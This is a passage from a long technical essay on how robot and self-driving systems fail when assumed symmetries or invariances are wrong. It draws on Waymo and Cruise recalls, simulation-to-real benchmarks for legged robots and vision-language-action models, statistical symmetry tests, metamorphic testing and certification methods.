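Missing logic for a rare case is a plausible alternative explanation for the towed pickup. The software may have had a category for towed vehicles that covered only those following in line. If so, an engineer would fix the problem by adding a case, and experiments with rotated scenes would not have been relevant. Either an over-generalised rule or a missing case could explain the same behaviour, but they lead to different tests. With an over-generalised rule, the error should grow smoothly with the towing angle, whereas with a missing case it should appear suddenly when the software stops recognising the combination of vehicles.

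The collision at the officer's intersection could be due to poor occlusion handling, meaning how the software accounts for what it cannot see. The car lost sight of the officer and also failed to allow for a vehicle behind an obstruction. More caution about hidden areas might have prevented the collision even if the software had discarded the officer's command. But Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that moved off while a school bus was still signalling, so the company's difficulty with stop commands may not be limited to hidden officers.

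In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan offers a broader explanation, that driving is social behaviour and software struggles when people improvise their own order on the road. This reasonably explains why hand-directed intersections are hard in general. It explains this collision less well, because the car interpreted the officer's gesture correctly and stopped. The car then lost the command, which suggests a problem with memory more than with social understanding.

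### How rare and how serious the failures were

| Collision | Vehicles in the recall | Collisions reported | Injuries | From first collision to completed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | 300 | 1 | Not stated in the filing | 2 days |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 2 | None | 32 days |
| Waymo, officer | 4,488 | 1 | None in the probable crash notice | 182 days |

Both companies stressed that the failures were unusual. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the bus collision an "anomalous occurrence" and presents the recall as voluntary, in the interest of transparency. Waymo said encounters with vehicles towed this way were exceptionally rare, and that both contacts were low in severity because the vehicles were travelling in the same direction at similar speeds. In the 2026 crash notice, Waymo gave a speed of 8 mph, although both cars needed towing. In Engadget's *Waymo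 recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson described the November 2026 recalls as standard steps in the company's approach to safety.

Rarity can mean two things here, because the rate of collisions is a product:

collisions per year = encounters per year × chance of a collision in each encounter

Waymo's statement is about the number of encounters. The chance of a collision in each encounter may have been high, since two cars hit the same pickup within minutes. Waymo did not report how many of its cars passed the pickup safely, so nobody outside the company can calculate that chance.

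The number of encounters also grows with the fleet. The 2026 recall covers about ten times as many vehicles as the one over the pickup, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the 2026 recall appears to include Waymo's whole driverless fleet. If each car drives as far as before on similar roads, a situation that a fleet of 444 cars would meet once in ten years would occur about once a year for a fleet of 4,488. Each additional kind of rare situation adds to the total. Waymo has also issued recalls over closed freeway lanes and over flooded lanes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

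Recalls are a poor guide to which of the two errors is more common, because collisions are reported, whereas braking for a harmless shadow usually isn't. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious. Some of that caution could reflect insufficient invariance, but other causes are possible. In one case, a car stopped on a freeway because of a routing error.

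The same article gives Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. That figure is compatible with the recalls, because a system can have a good average record and still fail almost every time it meets one particular arrangement of vehicles.

### What an engineer can observe

Over-trust in a rule about motion often produces smooth, confident predictions that observations repeatedly contradict. In the towing example, the software would keep predicting that the pickup was about to swing into line, while the pickup stayed 1.4 m to the side. Random measurement errors fall on both sides of the true value. If they were independent, ten in a row would fall on the same side only about 0.2% of the time. Real tracking errors persist from one moment to the next, so an engineer needs a longer run of errors on one side before ruling out chance.

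In the bus case, this sign would have been visible only if the software was still measuring the rear section. At the officer's intersection, it might not have appeared at all, because the intersection looked clear and nothing contradicted the car's decision until the other vehicle emerged.

Errors that recur in the same geometry are another sign. Two Waymo cars hit one pickup because they ran the same software and approached the same arrangement from behind. Sorting errors by the angle between connected vehicles, or by which parts are hidden, is more likely to expose such a pattern than sorting them by street or date. A blind spot in a sensor can also cause a recurring error. An engineer can test for this by recreating the arrangement in a different part of the sensor's view. The error should disappear if a blind spot caused it, and remain if the rule for towed vehicles is wrong.

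A decision that flips when an irrelevant detail changes is a sign of insufficient invariance. An engineer could replay the recording from the intersection with the cross traffic removed, so that the officer stays in view. If the car then waits, its decision depended on seeing the officer continuously. The comparison is informative only if the changed detail really is irrelevant. Any decision between stopping and going has to flip at some point, so a car that accepts a 4.1-second gap in traffic but refuses a 4.0-second one may be working as intended.

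## What simulation results show about performance in the field

Engineers usually test a learned controller in simulation first, because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking. But every simulator contains its programmer's assumptions. If the programmer models the robot and its surroundings as symmetric, a controller that relies on the symmetry will do well in simulation even if the real robot is lopsided.

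### How a simulator makes a symmetry exact

*On discrete symmetries of robotics systems* (2023) sets out the conditions for exact left-right symmetry in a robot. The robot's body must have the same mass distribution on both sides, its left and right legs must be mirror images, and matching joints must have the same limits on position, speed and torque. A real robot meets these conditions only within manufacturing tolerances, but a simulated one can meet them exactly because the programmer can describe one leg and reuse the numbers for the other. The simulated motors are then identical too, and the ground is level by default.

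A simulated camera can also sit exactly on the robot's centre line and point straight ahead, so that flipping its picture gives the picture it would take of the mirrored scene. If a real camera sits 1 cm to one side, the flipped picture shows every object 2 cm from where it should be. If the camera points 1 degree to one side, an object a metre away appears about 3.5 cm out of place.

When a robot stands upright and every reading on its left equals the matching reading on its right, a controller with built-in mirror symmetry must send the same command to both sides. If the left motors deliver 10% less torque than the right ones, the robot starts to lean, and the controller can respond only once the lean shows up in the readings. This limitation does not hurt performance in a simulator with identical motors. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (Su, Huang and colleagues,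 2024) addresses part of the problem by giving the controller a clock signal for the gait. The clock lets the robot step with one leg at a time, but it carries no information about which motors are weak.

### Left-right symmetry on real legged robots

*On discrete symmetries of robotics systems*, the longer paper behind the contact-detection work by Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues, compared three kinds of network on two problems. In the first, the networks estimated the momentum of two robots, and the right answers came from an exactly symmetric formula. In the second, they used sensor readings to detect which feet of a real Mini-Cheetah were gripping the ground. Networks with built-in symmetry generally did best on both, followed by networks trained on mirrored data. The second result is better evidence about performance in the field, because the real robot is only approximately symmetric.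 But the networks only classified recordings, so their mistakes could not make the robot stumble, and the contact labels used as the right answers were themselves an algorithm's estimates, made afterwards.

*Morphological Symmetries in Robotics* (2024) describes the symmetry of a robot's body as "unaffected by time, specific motion tasks, or the operational environment". This is true of the design, but an individual robot can be asymmetric because its battery sits off-centre or one knee has worn more than the other.

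Su and colleagues tested how this difference affects control. They trained four-legged robots in simulation to push doors open while standing up, dribble a football, turn on two legs and walk up a slope on two legs. One policy did not use symmetry, another trained on mirrored copies of its experience, and a third had the symmetry built in. The built-in version earned the highest training reward on all four tasks. They then ran two of the tasks on real robots without further training.

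| Real task | No symmetry | Mirrored training data | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing doors | Fell over | Often relied on one front leg and pushed weakly | Opened left- and right-handed doors after training only on right-handed ones |
| Turning on two legs | Failed | Completed 9 of 10 trials | Turned both ways, but was less robust |

For turning, the versions ranked in the opposite order on hardware from their order in simulation. Su and colleagues attribute this to uneven mass and differences between motors. They argue that such flaws matter little when the main symmetry lies in the task, such as a door that can open either way, and much more when the robot has to balance on two legs. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not report measuring either flaw. They also gave no trial count for the built-in version, and 9 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success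 rate from 60% to 98%.

They also suggest that the policy that used mirrored data adapted to the real robot's asymmetries during training. That can't be literally right, because the policy was trained only in simulation. It may have learned to handle asymmetric robots in general, since the simulator varied the properties of the joints.

The policy without symmetry also walked without falling in simulation but failed on hardware, apparently because its awkward gait depended on inaccurate simulated contact with the ground. Symmetry protected the other two policies from that flaw, so simulator errors don't always favour the symmetric model. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) argues more generally for strict symmetry, on the grounds that methods that only encourage symmetry achieve it loosely and perform only moderately. The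 turning trials suggest that some looseness can help when the robot itself is not perfectly symmetric.

### Robot policies that follow instructions

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where the best models succeed in well over 90% of attempts. Any rule these models follow for changing their actions when a camera or an object moves is learned rather than built in.

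*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, including the camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moves the objects, among other changes. It points out that the standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with shifts too small to see, so a model can score well by memorising movements.

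Several papers ran the LIBERO-Plus tests on newer models. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested w²VLA. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as which actions to take.

Physical tests are rarer than simulated ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained the model π0.5 on a real UR5e arm with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They then moved the camera's tripod, or moved the table and tripod together by 10 cm, which has the same effect as moving the arm's base.

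| Source | Model | What changed | Success before | Success after | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | π0 | Arm's starting pose | 94.2% | 6.6% | Simulated |
| Fei and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | Simulated |
| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0 | Object positions | Above 90% | 0% | Simulated |
| *RoboSeed* | ABot-M0 | Camera | 96.8% | 65.7% | Simulated |
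| *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* | w²VLA | Camera | 88.6% | 9.8% | Simulated |
| *ΔWAM* | ΔWAM | Arm's starting pose | 98.2% | 96.2% | Simulated |
| *ΔWAM* | ΔWAM | Camera | 98.2% | 60.9% | Simulated |
| Li and colleagues | π0.5 | Camera | 92.5% | 60.0% | Physical |
| Li and colleagues | π0.5 | Arm's base | 92.5% | 40.0% | Physical |
| Li and colleagues | π0.5 | Camera and base | 92.5% | 30.0% | Physical |

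These failures include both of the errors seen in the recalled vehicles. Moving the camera does not change where the arm should go, so a model that then reaches for the wrong place is insufficiently invariant. A model is excessively invariant if it keeps reaching for an object's old position after the object has moved. Models in Zhou and colleagues' tests did this, and even closed the gripper on empty air after the researchers had removed the object. In Li and colleagues' hardest task, putting toast into a toaster, the toaster was in the same spot in every demonstration. After the base moved, the arm reached for the slot's old position in almost every trial.

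Excessive invariance can also be mistaken for robustness. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction reduced most models' performance relatively little. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the model kept fetching the original one.

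Changing the arm's starting pose, which made π0 fail in 2025, lowered ΔWAM's score by only two points, so that weakness is not inherent in robots of this kind. Camera changes remain harder for most models. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58.3% after simulated camera changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the highest score without perturbations, fell to 40.2%, so that score would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for a site where cameras get knocked. However, *RoboSeed* warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between kinds of change, because the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus may be larger than the lighting changes.

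In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hardware changes at five levels of severity in 881,500 simulated attempts. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The mildest level includes a 2-degree twist of the camera and a 1 cm shift of the base. The valid regime of these models therefore extends only a little beyond the training set-up.

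### When the simulator supplies the answer

A perturbation test can still be too easy if the simulator supplies the policy with information that a real robot lacks. Li and colleagues found an example in LIBERO. If a cup stands 50 cm in front of an arm and somebody moves the arm's base back by 5 cm, the arm has to reach 55 cm, but it has no sensor that reports the move. LIBERO gives positions and commands in coordinates fixed to the room, so the cup's coordinates don't change, and the simulator uses the base's true position to carry out the old command correctly.

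The simulator thus makes the policy's output invariant to base shifts, and the test score counts that invariance as the policy's own. When Li and colleagues switched to coordinates fixed to the arm's assumed base position, the performance drop from the largest base shifts grew from 10.5 points to 22 for a public version of π0.5. On the physical arm, a shift of similar size lowered the performance of their own version by 52.5 points. The physical tasks and arm were different, so the remaining gap between the simulated and physical results isn't purely simulator error.

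Cui and colleagues found a similar effect with sensor noise. Adding noise to the arm's reported position did not reduce success, but the noise reached only the policy. The low-level controller that moves the joints still read the true position. When they gave the controller a position with 2 cm of noise, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell from 96% to 47%. On a real arm, one faulty joint sensor could give wrong readings to both the policy and the controller.

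### Domain randomisation

Engineers usually compensate for an unrealistic simulator with *domain randomisation*. They train the policy over many random values of friction, lighting and motor strength, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation. Test designers use the same idea. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with randomised conditions built in.

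Randomisation prepares a policy only for the variations that someone chose. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on the LIBERO-Plus changes. The extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the camera moved and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it turned. The two versions' success rates stayed within two percentage points of each other for hardware changes that don't involve the cameras, such as a shifted base or commands that run in a rotated frame.

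Even a well-chosen training range can leave out conditions found in the field. Suppose an engineer trains the box-pushing robot on level tables with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4. On the table with the 5-degree tilt, a downhill push slides the box as far as it would on a level table with a coefficient of 0.21, and an uphill push as far as on one with 0.39. Both values lie inside the training range, so each slide on its own resembles one from training. But the training never includes a table that is slippery in one direction and rough in the other. A policy that estimates friction from its first push wouldn't solve this, because after a downhill push it would settle on 0.21 and expect the next uphill push to slide the box farther than it does.

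Randomisation can also leave a simulator's bias towards symmetry in place. If the strengths of the left and right motors vary independently over the same range, nearly every simulated robot has one side weaker than the other, but its mirror image is equally likely. A policy that follows the mirror rule therefore loses nothing on average in simulation, although a real robot may have the same weak side every day.

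Lopsided simulated robots may still disturb the training of a symmetric policy. Su and colleagues' policy with built-in symmetry opened 65.7% of simulated doors after training only on right-handed ones, and 59.9% after training on both kinds. They suggest that random joint properties make the two kinds of door conflict in training, because mirrored experience from one side no longer matches actual experience on the other. With three training runs per version and a spread of around 20 points between runs, the difference could easily be chance.

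### What a high correlation permits

Developers can check a simulator by running several policies both in it and on a real robot, then correlating the success rates. Li and colleagues' results allow this check for five methods. Two are ordinary ways of training π0.5. The other three estimate how far the camera and base have moved, or are given the true values, and then correct the policy's inputs and outputs. The table compares each method's average success rate under the largest simulated shifts with its average under the physical shifts.

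| Method | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.3% | 43.3% |
| Standard training with cropped and rotated images | 64.8% | 49.2% |
| Estimated correction | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Estimated correction, with training to match | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Correction from the true shifts, with training to match | 86.8% | 85.4% |

The correlation is above 0.99, and the methods rank in the same order in both columns. An engineer choosing among these five for a site where cameras and bases shift could reasonably rely on the simulated ranking. But all five are variants of one model, so the correlation is little evidence that simulation would rank unrelated models correctly.

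The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. It would stay the same if every physical score were half the simulated one. Here the simulated scores were most inflated for the methods where a warning was most needed. They were 15 points too high for standard training and only 3 points too high for the estimated correction with matching training.

The correlation also depends on which test conditions are included. With the camera and base in their original places, all five methods succeed in 91% to 95% of physical trials, and the correlation with their simulated scores drops to about 0.3. It drops because there are no real differences between the methods under these conditions and their order is down to chance, not because the simulator has become less accurate.

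A correlation between simulated and real results covers only changes that both tests include. If five box-pushing controllers all rely on the rotation rule, tests on a simulated level table and a real one could rank them identically, yet all five would still fail on a slope.

### Learned simulators and the circularity argument

A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings to predict what the sensors will show after a given action, whereas the simulators discussed so far use hand-written physics. To use a world model as a test environment, an engineer gives the policy a starting image, feeds the policy's action to the world model, passes the predicted image back to the policy and repeats. *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists the use of world models as evaluators among current efforts towards fairer testing. World models are attractive because they can reproduce cloth, crowds or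 spray from a wet road without anyone writing equations for them.

The objection is circularity. Let t(x) be what really happens in situation x, f(x) what the policy expects, and m(x) what the world model shows. Suppose that both networks have learned from recordings that contain x but not gx, that both are right about x, and that both extend the same symmetry to gx. Then

f(gx) = g f(x) = g m(x) = m(gx)

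The policy's expectation matches the simulated outcome exactly, so the test shows no error. The real error is the gap between g t(x) and t(gx), which measures how far the symmetry is from holding. If both networks have learned only from downhill pushes on the tilted table, the world model predicts that the box will slide just as far uphill, and the policy passes although the real box would stop short. Even a million simulated pushes would not reveal this error.

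The same could happen with a self-driving car. A fleet's recordings might show many articulated buses with a hidden front section, nearly all moving at a steady speed. A predictor and a world model trained on those recordings could both learn that the hidden front keeps moving. The simulated bus would then rarely brake the way the real bus did before the Cruise car hit it in San Francisco. This example is hypothetical, as Cruise did not mention a learned simulator in its recall filing.

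The argument is strongest when the policy and the test environment are built from the same model, which is becoming easier to arrange. Cosmos Policy, one of the models that Cui and colleagues tested, is a video-prediction model further trained to control a robot. Another, LingBot-VA, also builds on a world model. These two had the lowest success rates of all nine models when the control loop ran at a different rate from the one in training. Cosmos Policy fell from 97.3% to 41.9%, and LingBot-VA, tested on only one group of tasks, fell from 95.0% to 31.8%. One possible explanation is that a video model learns how far things move between frames and applies that step even when the time between frames has changed. If so, a test environment built from the same video model would have the same fault, and testing in it would not reveal the problem.

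A learned simulator can train on far more data than the policy does, including data from other robots, failed attempts and ordinary video, so it may have seen the uphill pushes missing from the policy's training data. Its mistakes would then differ from the policy's, and testing the policy in it could expose the false symmetry. A hand-written simulator can also share the policy's mistakes, since an engineer who believes that all tables are level may build that belief into both.

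The reply works only if the extra data really contain the missing situations, and the world model's general accuracy doesn't establish that. Comparing its predictions with recordings it has not trained on doesn't establish it either if those recordings come from the same fleet or the same workbench, because they have the same gaps and the check measures the error at x again. Hand-written physics has an advantage because an engineer can read the slope in the settings and change it to 5 degrees. With a world model, the engineer can ask for a sloping table but has to trust that the network has learned what a slope does to a sliding box.

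Independent evidence has to come from a measurement at gx, and a few physical trials can be enough if the symmetry is badly wrong. After the base shift, π0.5 succeeded in 40% of Li and colleagues' physical trials. At that rate, the chance of five successes in a row is about 1%, so even five trials would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Ruling out a false symmetry that spoils one attempt in fifty, with 95% confidence, takes about 150 successes without a failure. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests policies under poor or outdated camera images, ran about 196,000 simulated attempts and 200 physical ones. Dividing 200 trials equally among ten kinds of change would leave 20 for each, enough to reliably catch a failure like the one with the moved base but not one that happens once in fifty attempts.

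## Testing and certifying a symmetry before deployment

Physical trials are slow and expensive, so engineers also look for evidence in recorded data and in the model itself. Statistical tests can reveal whether the recorded situations and answers are symmetric. Metamorphic tests transform an input and check how the output changes. Certificates prove that an output stays the same over a range of transformations. A bad model can still pass a metamorphic test or be certified if the engineer has assumed the wrong symmetry.

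### Whether the recorded situations are symmetric

*To Augment or Not to Augment*, by Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, describes a test that uses only the recorded inputs, without their answers:

1. Divide the inputs at random into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation, such as a rotation, to each input in one half.
3. Train a small network to tell the transformed inputs from the untouched ones.
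4. Measure the network's accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

If every heading is equally common, rotated inputs look just like unrotated ones, so no network can tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy. Accuracy can approach 100% if every object faces the same way.

Suppose the box-pushing robot's recorded pushes are spread evenly over a share q of the circle. Labeling every push inside that range "untouched" gives the best possible accuracy, 1 − q/2. That accuracy would be 75% if the pushes covered half the circle, and about 97% if they all fell within 10 degrees of north. A poorly trained network scores lower, so a score near 50% is weaker evidence of symmetry than a high score is of asymmetry.

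Lawrence and colleagues found strong asymmetry in standard data sets:

| Data | Transformation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Quarter turns | 86.9% |
| Small molecules (QM7b) | 3D rotation | 89.7% |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 3D rotation | 98.3% |
| 3D models of objects (ModelNet40) | 3D rotation | 93.9% |
| Crystals written as text | Reordering the atoms | 95% |

The digits score is close to the maximum possible accuracy of 87.5%. The maximum is below 100% because one in four random quarter turns leaves the image unchanged.

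The test behind these scores, like LieGAN, uses only inputs, so it cannot show whether a symmetry is true. A molecule's energy is the same at every orientation, and the QM9 molecules probably line up only because the software that generated them can align its output by default. Pushes spread evenly over the tilted table would get a low score of 50%, even though the symmetry is false there. A high score does indicate that the symmetry is untested for some transformations.

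The scores also didn't predict whether training on rotated copies would help. On ModelNet40, this training lowered accuracy on the original, aligned test objects from 78.1% to 62.0%. On QM9, it reduced the error in predicting the size of a molecule's electric dipole by about 11%, even though the test molecules were aligned too. A second measurement, of how well a network can predict the answer from orientation alone, offers a partial explanation. For ModelNet40, orientation gave an accuracy of 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the QM9 properties, it reduced the error by only about 2% to 5%.

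Lawrence and colleagues therefore advise caution with symmetric methods when orientation helps predict the answer, unless the model has to handle unfamiliar orientations. The ModelNet40 results support that exception. Accuracy on randomly rotated objects was 16.9% without rotated training data and 62.4% with it. But the advice depends on the true answers following the symmetry, which a robot designer still has to establish.

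### Whether the recorded answers follow the rule

Testing the answers requires a different method. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, test whether outcomes transform along with inputs. For the box-pusher, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. Turn each recorded push to face north, and turn its outcome with it.
2. Give each push a new heading, drawn from recorded pushes with a similar layout, and turn it and its outcome to match.
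3. Measure how far the real data differ from the reshuffled data.
4. Repeat the comparison between pairs of reshuffled sets, say B times, and count the k comparisons in which the difference is at least as large.

The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B). If it is below 5%, the engineer rejects the symmetry. When the symmetry holds and the new headings come from the right distribution, the engineer mistakenly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

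Chiu and colleagues tried the tests on simulated particle collisions, where the momentum of one particle should rotate with that of another. With 100 collisions per test, the tests rejected this true symmetry in at most 0.5% of 1,000 repetitions. When the researchers paired particles from different collisions, the tests rejected it in 82% to 92% of repetitions. A slight tilt is harder to detect than these mismatched pairs, which break the relationship completely.

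In the earlier tilted-table example, where the measurement error is 4 cm, simply comparing the average uphill and downhill slides takes about 35 pushes in each direction to detect the 2.7 cm difference 80% of the time. With five pushes in each direction, the comparison detects the difference only about 19% of the time, even though assuming the false symmetry already makes predictions worse with that much data. *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) describes a test that needs a bound on the noise in advance, because more noise makes asymmetry harder to identify.

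Failing to reject a symmetry is therefore not evidence that it holds. To get such evidence, an engineer should set a tolerance and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. With the same measurement error, the robot would need about 275 pushes in each direction to show that opposite pushes on a level table differ by less than 1 cm. If every recorded push goes north, recording more northward pushes will not help, because reshuffling identical headings leaves the data unchanged.

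The engineer also has to choose which transformations to test. *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the transformation that changes a data distribution most can be computationally intractable. But under mild conditions, the largest change is at most four times the average change over random transformations, because any rotation can be split into two random ones, so a large change at one rotation must also appear at many others. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extends this approach to several other measures of the difference between distributions.

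Soleymani and colleagues also show how to test a large set of transformations by checking a few that generate the rest. An engineer can cover all 360 whole-degree rotations by checking nine, of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 degrees, because any of the 360 is a sum of at most eight of these. Checking only the 1-degree rotation would be enough for an exact symmetry, but the small errors in an approximate one could add up over as many as 180 one-degree steps.

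An engineer testing for mirror symmetry may not know exactly where the mirror plane lies. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) tests for a reflection whose axis or plane has to be inferred from the same data. If the data vary by a different amount along each of their main directions, the search can be limited to reflections that map each of those directions to itself or its opposite, because no other reflection can preserve the distribution.

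The test by Chiu and colleagues also works on a trained model if the model's predictions replace the recorded answers. For a digit classifier trained on rotated images, the rejection rate settled near 5%, as expected for a perfectly invariant model, after about 30 passes through the data. The test checks only consistency, so a network can reach that rate and still misread the digits.

If the data pass the symmetry test but the model fails it, the model may be too small. According to *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026), a model that can't represent everything may do best by handling some directions well and neglecting others. Limited capacity is a plausible cause if the model has a lower loss than the best symmetric model of the same size. Averaging the model's predictions over transformed inputs restores the symmetry, but a smaller network trained to imitate the average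 can lose it again.

### Metamorphic testing

Nobody can write down the right steering angle for every street scene, but a tester can often state how the angle should change when the scene does. *Metamorphic testing* uses such statements in place of known answers:

1. Run the model on a recorded or simulated situation x, called the source case.
2. Apply a transformation g to produce a follow-up case gx.
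3. State how the output should change, and with what tolerance. This statement is the *metamorphic relation*.
4. Run the model on gx and count a violation if the two outputs break the relation.

Equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), is one possible relation. Others are inequalities, such as "the car should drive more slowly in fog".

In March 2018, researchers reported a fault they had found this way in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, which confirmed the error. They tested the relation that stray laser points outside the drivable area should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. In each test, they added random points to 1,000 recorded frames, which normally held more than 100,000 points each. The software found fewer obstacles than before in 2.7% of frames with 10 extra points, 12.1% with 100, and 33.5% with 1,000.

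Apollo was not invariant enough, and metamorphic testing is well suited to finding that kind of fault. The researchers compared only the number of obstacles detected, so they would have missed a frame in which one car vanished and a false obstacle appeared in its place.

Applying the intended transformation can be difficult. Researchers at a Fraunhofer institute tested a simulated drone by rotating its surroundings, and it had trouble landing in some orientations. They had rotated the objects but not the sun, so a shadow fell across the landing pad. The test exposed a weakness in the drone's vision, but it did not show a failure of rotational symmetry, because only part of the scene had rotated.

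*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates most of the process. Language models derived relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules, and image-editing software then added red lights, pedestrians and other objects to recorded scenes, or changed the weather. Six networks that predict speed and steering from camera images violated the relations in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the network and the region. The researchers set the tolerances from the spread of the networks' predictions, so each network's rate depends partly on which others they tested.

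Only 41% of the German follow-up cases and 48% of the Californian ones passed automatic validity checks, mainly because the image editing often failed. Liang and colleagues then asked 15 licensed drivers to judge the networks' behaviour in 118 of the valid pairs. The drivers and the test agreed in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Drivers considered the behaviour acceptable in about a third of the violations the test flagged, and the test missed about 39% of the failures the drivers saw. The drivers also disagreed considerably with each other, so their judgement is an imperfect standard.

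Some of the relations are true only under certain conditions. In a separate study, three testing experts compared the relations with the traffic rules. One relation that drew an objection required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. Another required the car to keep its speed at a green light, even if it was standing still. Before each test, *AutoMT* tries to select only scenes in which the relation applies.

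Setting the tolerance also takes judgement. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), about vehicles that share sensor data, uses the relation that inserting an object should add one detection and leave the others unchanged. If a tester demands an exact match, a detected car whose outline shifts by a centimetre counts as a violation. An inserted lorry might also hide the car behind it, so a lost detection is not necessarily an error.

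*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) scores a violation by averaging its size over the critical part of a drive. This average helps a search program find bad cases, but a tester who used it to approve a car could overlook brief errors. A 10-degree steering error lasting 0.2 seconds averages only half a degree over four seconds.

### When the metamorphic relation is wrong

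A metamorphic test compares a model with the tester's relation, so a wrong relation passes a wrong model. Suppose that a tester of the box-pusher assumes that turning a push by 180 degrees leaves the sliding distance unchanged:

| Table | Model | Predictions, downhill and uphill | Violations | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Ignores direction | 4.2 cm for both | None | None |
| Tilted | Ignores direction | 4.7 cm for both | None | About 1.4 cm each way |
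| Tilted | Accurate | 6.0 cm and 3.3 cm | Every pair | None |

On the tilted table, the wrong model passes the test and the accurate one fails. Running more tests makes the tester more confident in the wrong choice. If the tester retrains the accurate model on the cases it "failed", using answers generated from the same relation, the model will learn the error.

The same problem can occur in tests of driving software. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle's speed changes. Suppose a pedestrian 3 m to the right of the car's path starts to cross, and the car will arrive in three seconds. At 1 m/s, the pedestrian will be directly in front of the car, but at 2 m/s, they will be 3 m past its path. The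 correct steering could easily differ between the two cases, yet a controller that ignores the pedestrian's speed would never violate the relation.

A wrong model can also satisfy a true relation if the relation is too weak. In one of the *AutoMT* cases, the relation required the car to slow down for a red light. The network slowed down, so it passed the test, but the drivers expected it to stop. *GenMorph* (2023), which describes an automatic search for relations, calls this a false negative, meaning that the relation holds even though the software gives a wrong answer for at least one of the two inputs. Doubling the release speed quadruples the sliding distance on both the level and the tilted table, but a direction-blind predictor can satisfy this relation too.

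*GenMorph* identifies false alarms by what the existing program does, which may differ from what its designers intended. If an engineer applied such a search to the direction-blind predictor, the search could accept the 180-degree rule because the predictor never breaks it. Engineers would then test later versions against a rule that reflects the predictor's mistake.

A relation used to test a model needs support from outside that model. For example, an engineer who has measured a surface's tilt with a spirit level can require the model to predict that an object slides farther when pushed downhill than when pushed uphill. A predictor that ignores direction gives the same distance for both, so it fails on the first pair of pushes.

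### Certificates over a range of transformations

A metamorphic test might check rotations of 10 and 11 degrees, but passing at both doesn't guarantee the result at 10.5. A certificate covers every angle in a range. It is usually a guarantee that a network's answer for one particular image stays the same at all of those angles.

One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate bounds on each pixel and carry them through the network. Suppose that a robot stops if pixel b is brighter than pixel a by more than 0.3. As the camera turns from 0 to 10 degrees, a rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 and b from 0.6 to 0.8. Pixel b stays brighter by 0.4, so the robot stops at every angle in this range.

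*Interval bounds* keep only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. They allow the impossible combination of b at 0.6 and a at 0.4, a difference of 0.2, so they cannot certify that the robot stops. DeepG, a method from 2019, uses *linear bounds*, which describe how each pixel changes with the angle. Both pixels rise by 0.02 per degree, so subtracting a from b cancels the changes and gives a bound of exactly 0.4 on the difference.

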